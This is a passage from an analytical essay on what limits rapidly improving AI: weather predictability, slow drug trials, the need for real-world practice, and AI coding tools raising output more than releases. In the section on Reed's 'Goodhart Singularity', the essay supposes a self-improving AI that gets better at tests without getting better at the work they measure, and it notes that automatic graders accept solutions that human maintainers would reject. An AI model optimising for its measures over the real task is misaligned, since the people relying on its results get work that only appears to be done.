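Nobody could have made those forecasts at the time, because finding the right adjustments required knowing the later weather. Some of the adjustments also seem to have corrected GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to a different AI model, its error fell by at most 21%. Tobias Selz and George Craig had also found in 2023 that an AI weather model didn't reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, which Lorenz's limit depends on. A model that leaves out this growth will make the atmosphere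 look more predictable than it is.

The two-week figure is less certain than it was, but the experiment doesn't show that cleverer analysis could beat it. Any improvement would have to come mostly from better measurements. A more intelligent mind might design better instruments, but someone would still have to build and install them.

### Experiments that take time

Some information doesn't exist until someone does an experiment. Testing whether a drug prevents broken bones over three years takes three years, however fast the researchers think. Chollet's argument that the environment is the bottleneck is strongest in cases like this.

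A more intelligent mind can still get more useful results by choosing better experiments. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. A mind that could recognise the successful ones in advance would get up to ten times as many drugs from the same number of trials, though each trial would take just as long. It would have to predict what a drug will do in the body from existing data, and nobody knows how far that is possible.

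### Whether skills need practice in the world

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) applies a similar argument to skills. He thinks AI systems may soon do AI research themselves, but he doubts that this would quickly make them superhuman at everything else. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Reed expects an AI that improves itself inside a data centre to get better at tests without getting equally better at the work the tests are meant to represent.

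Reed claims that nobody gets good at most things without practice. AI companies have a vast record of people writing code, but for most work they have only descriptions and advice. A biography of a president doesn't record how to become one, just as chess commentary is a poor substitute for games of chess. He thinks better sample efficiency can't solve this, because the necessary data doesn't exist.

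He also doubts that simulations could fill the gap, because a system can't judge whether it has improved at a task it doesn't yet understand. Even in programming, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known test. In business or politics, success depends on what other people want, which they often reveal only when they have to choose. Reed plans his strategy for weeks before playing a complicated board game, and his plan is usually useless within five minutes because the other players don't do what he expected.

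The last point is the strongest, because better reasoning can't recover a preference that nobody has formed yet. The claim about practice is weaker. People rarely lack relevant data entirely, since skills overlap, and they often succeed at things they have never done. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon at their first attempt, though nobody had done it before. They had practised in simulators, which engineers could build because they understood the physics. A simulator can replace much of the practice when the rules are well known, but not when people make them up as they go along.

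The donation experiment doesn't clearly support either side. A general-purpose model told to stress what each donation would achieve raised three times as much as the canvassers, who had typically had about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Reed could answer that text conversation and coding are the only kinds of work in which AI companies have an enormous amount of practice.

If Reed is right, machines will improve more slowly in many jobs, but he doesn't think superintelligence is impossible. Once companies put an AI to work, its copies could practise at the same time. If 64,000 copies, the number in the earlier example, each worked for a day and could combine what they learned, they would gain 175 years of experience. Copies help least where results take years to appear. For example, starting a thousand companies at once wouldn't shorten the wait to find out whether they survive.

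### More code and fewer releases

Even in programming, where AI has had the most practice, much of the extra work doesn't reach users. In September 2026 Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang reported that AI had raised developers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads hadn't risen to match.

Amdahl's law gives one possible explanation, which is that writing code was only about 36% of the work. Developers who wrote code 2.8 times as fast would then release 1.3 times as often, if the rest of the work, such as deciding what to build, reviewing changes and fixing faults, took as long as before. The 36% is a rough estimate, because the 180% increase is the highest figure in the study and some of the extra activity may have gone into small edits or unfinished projects.

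The study measured how much more developers produced with AI tools, most of which help them write code faster. A system better than developers at choosing what to build might have the opposite effect, with fewer releases and more downloads. These figures can't show whether it would.
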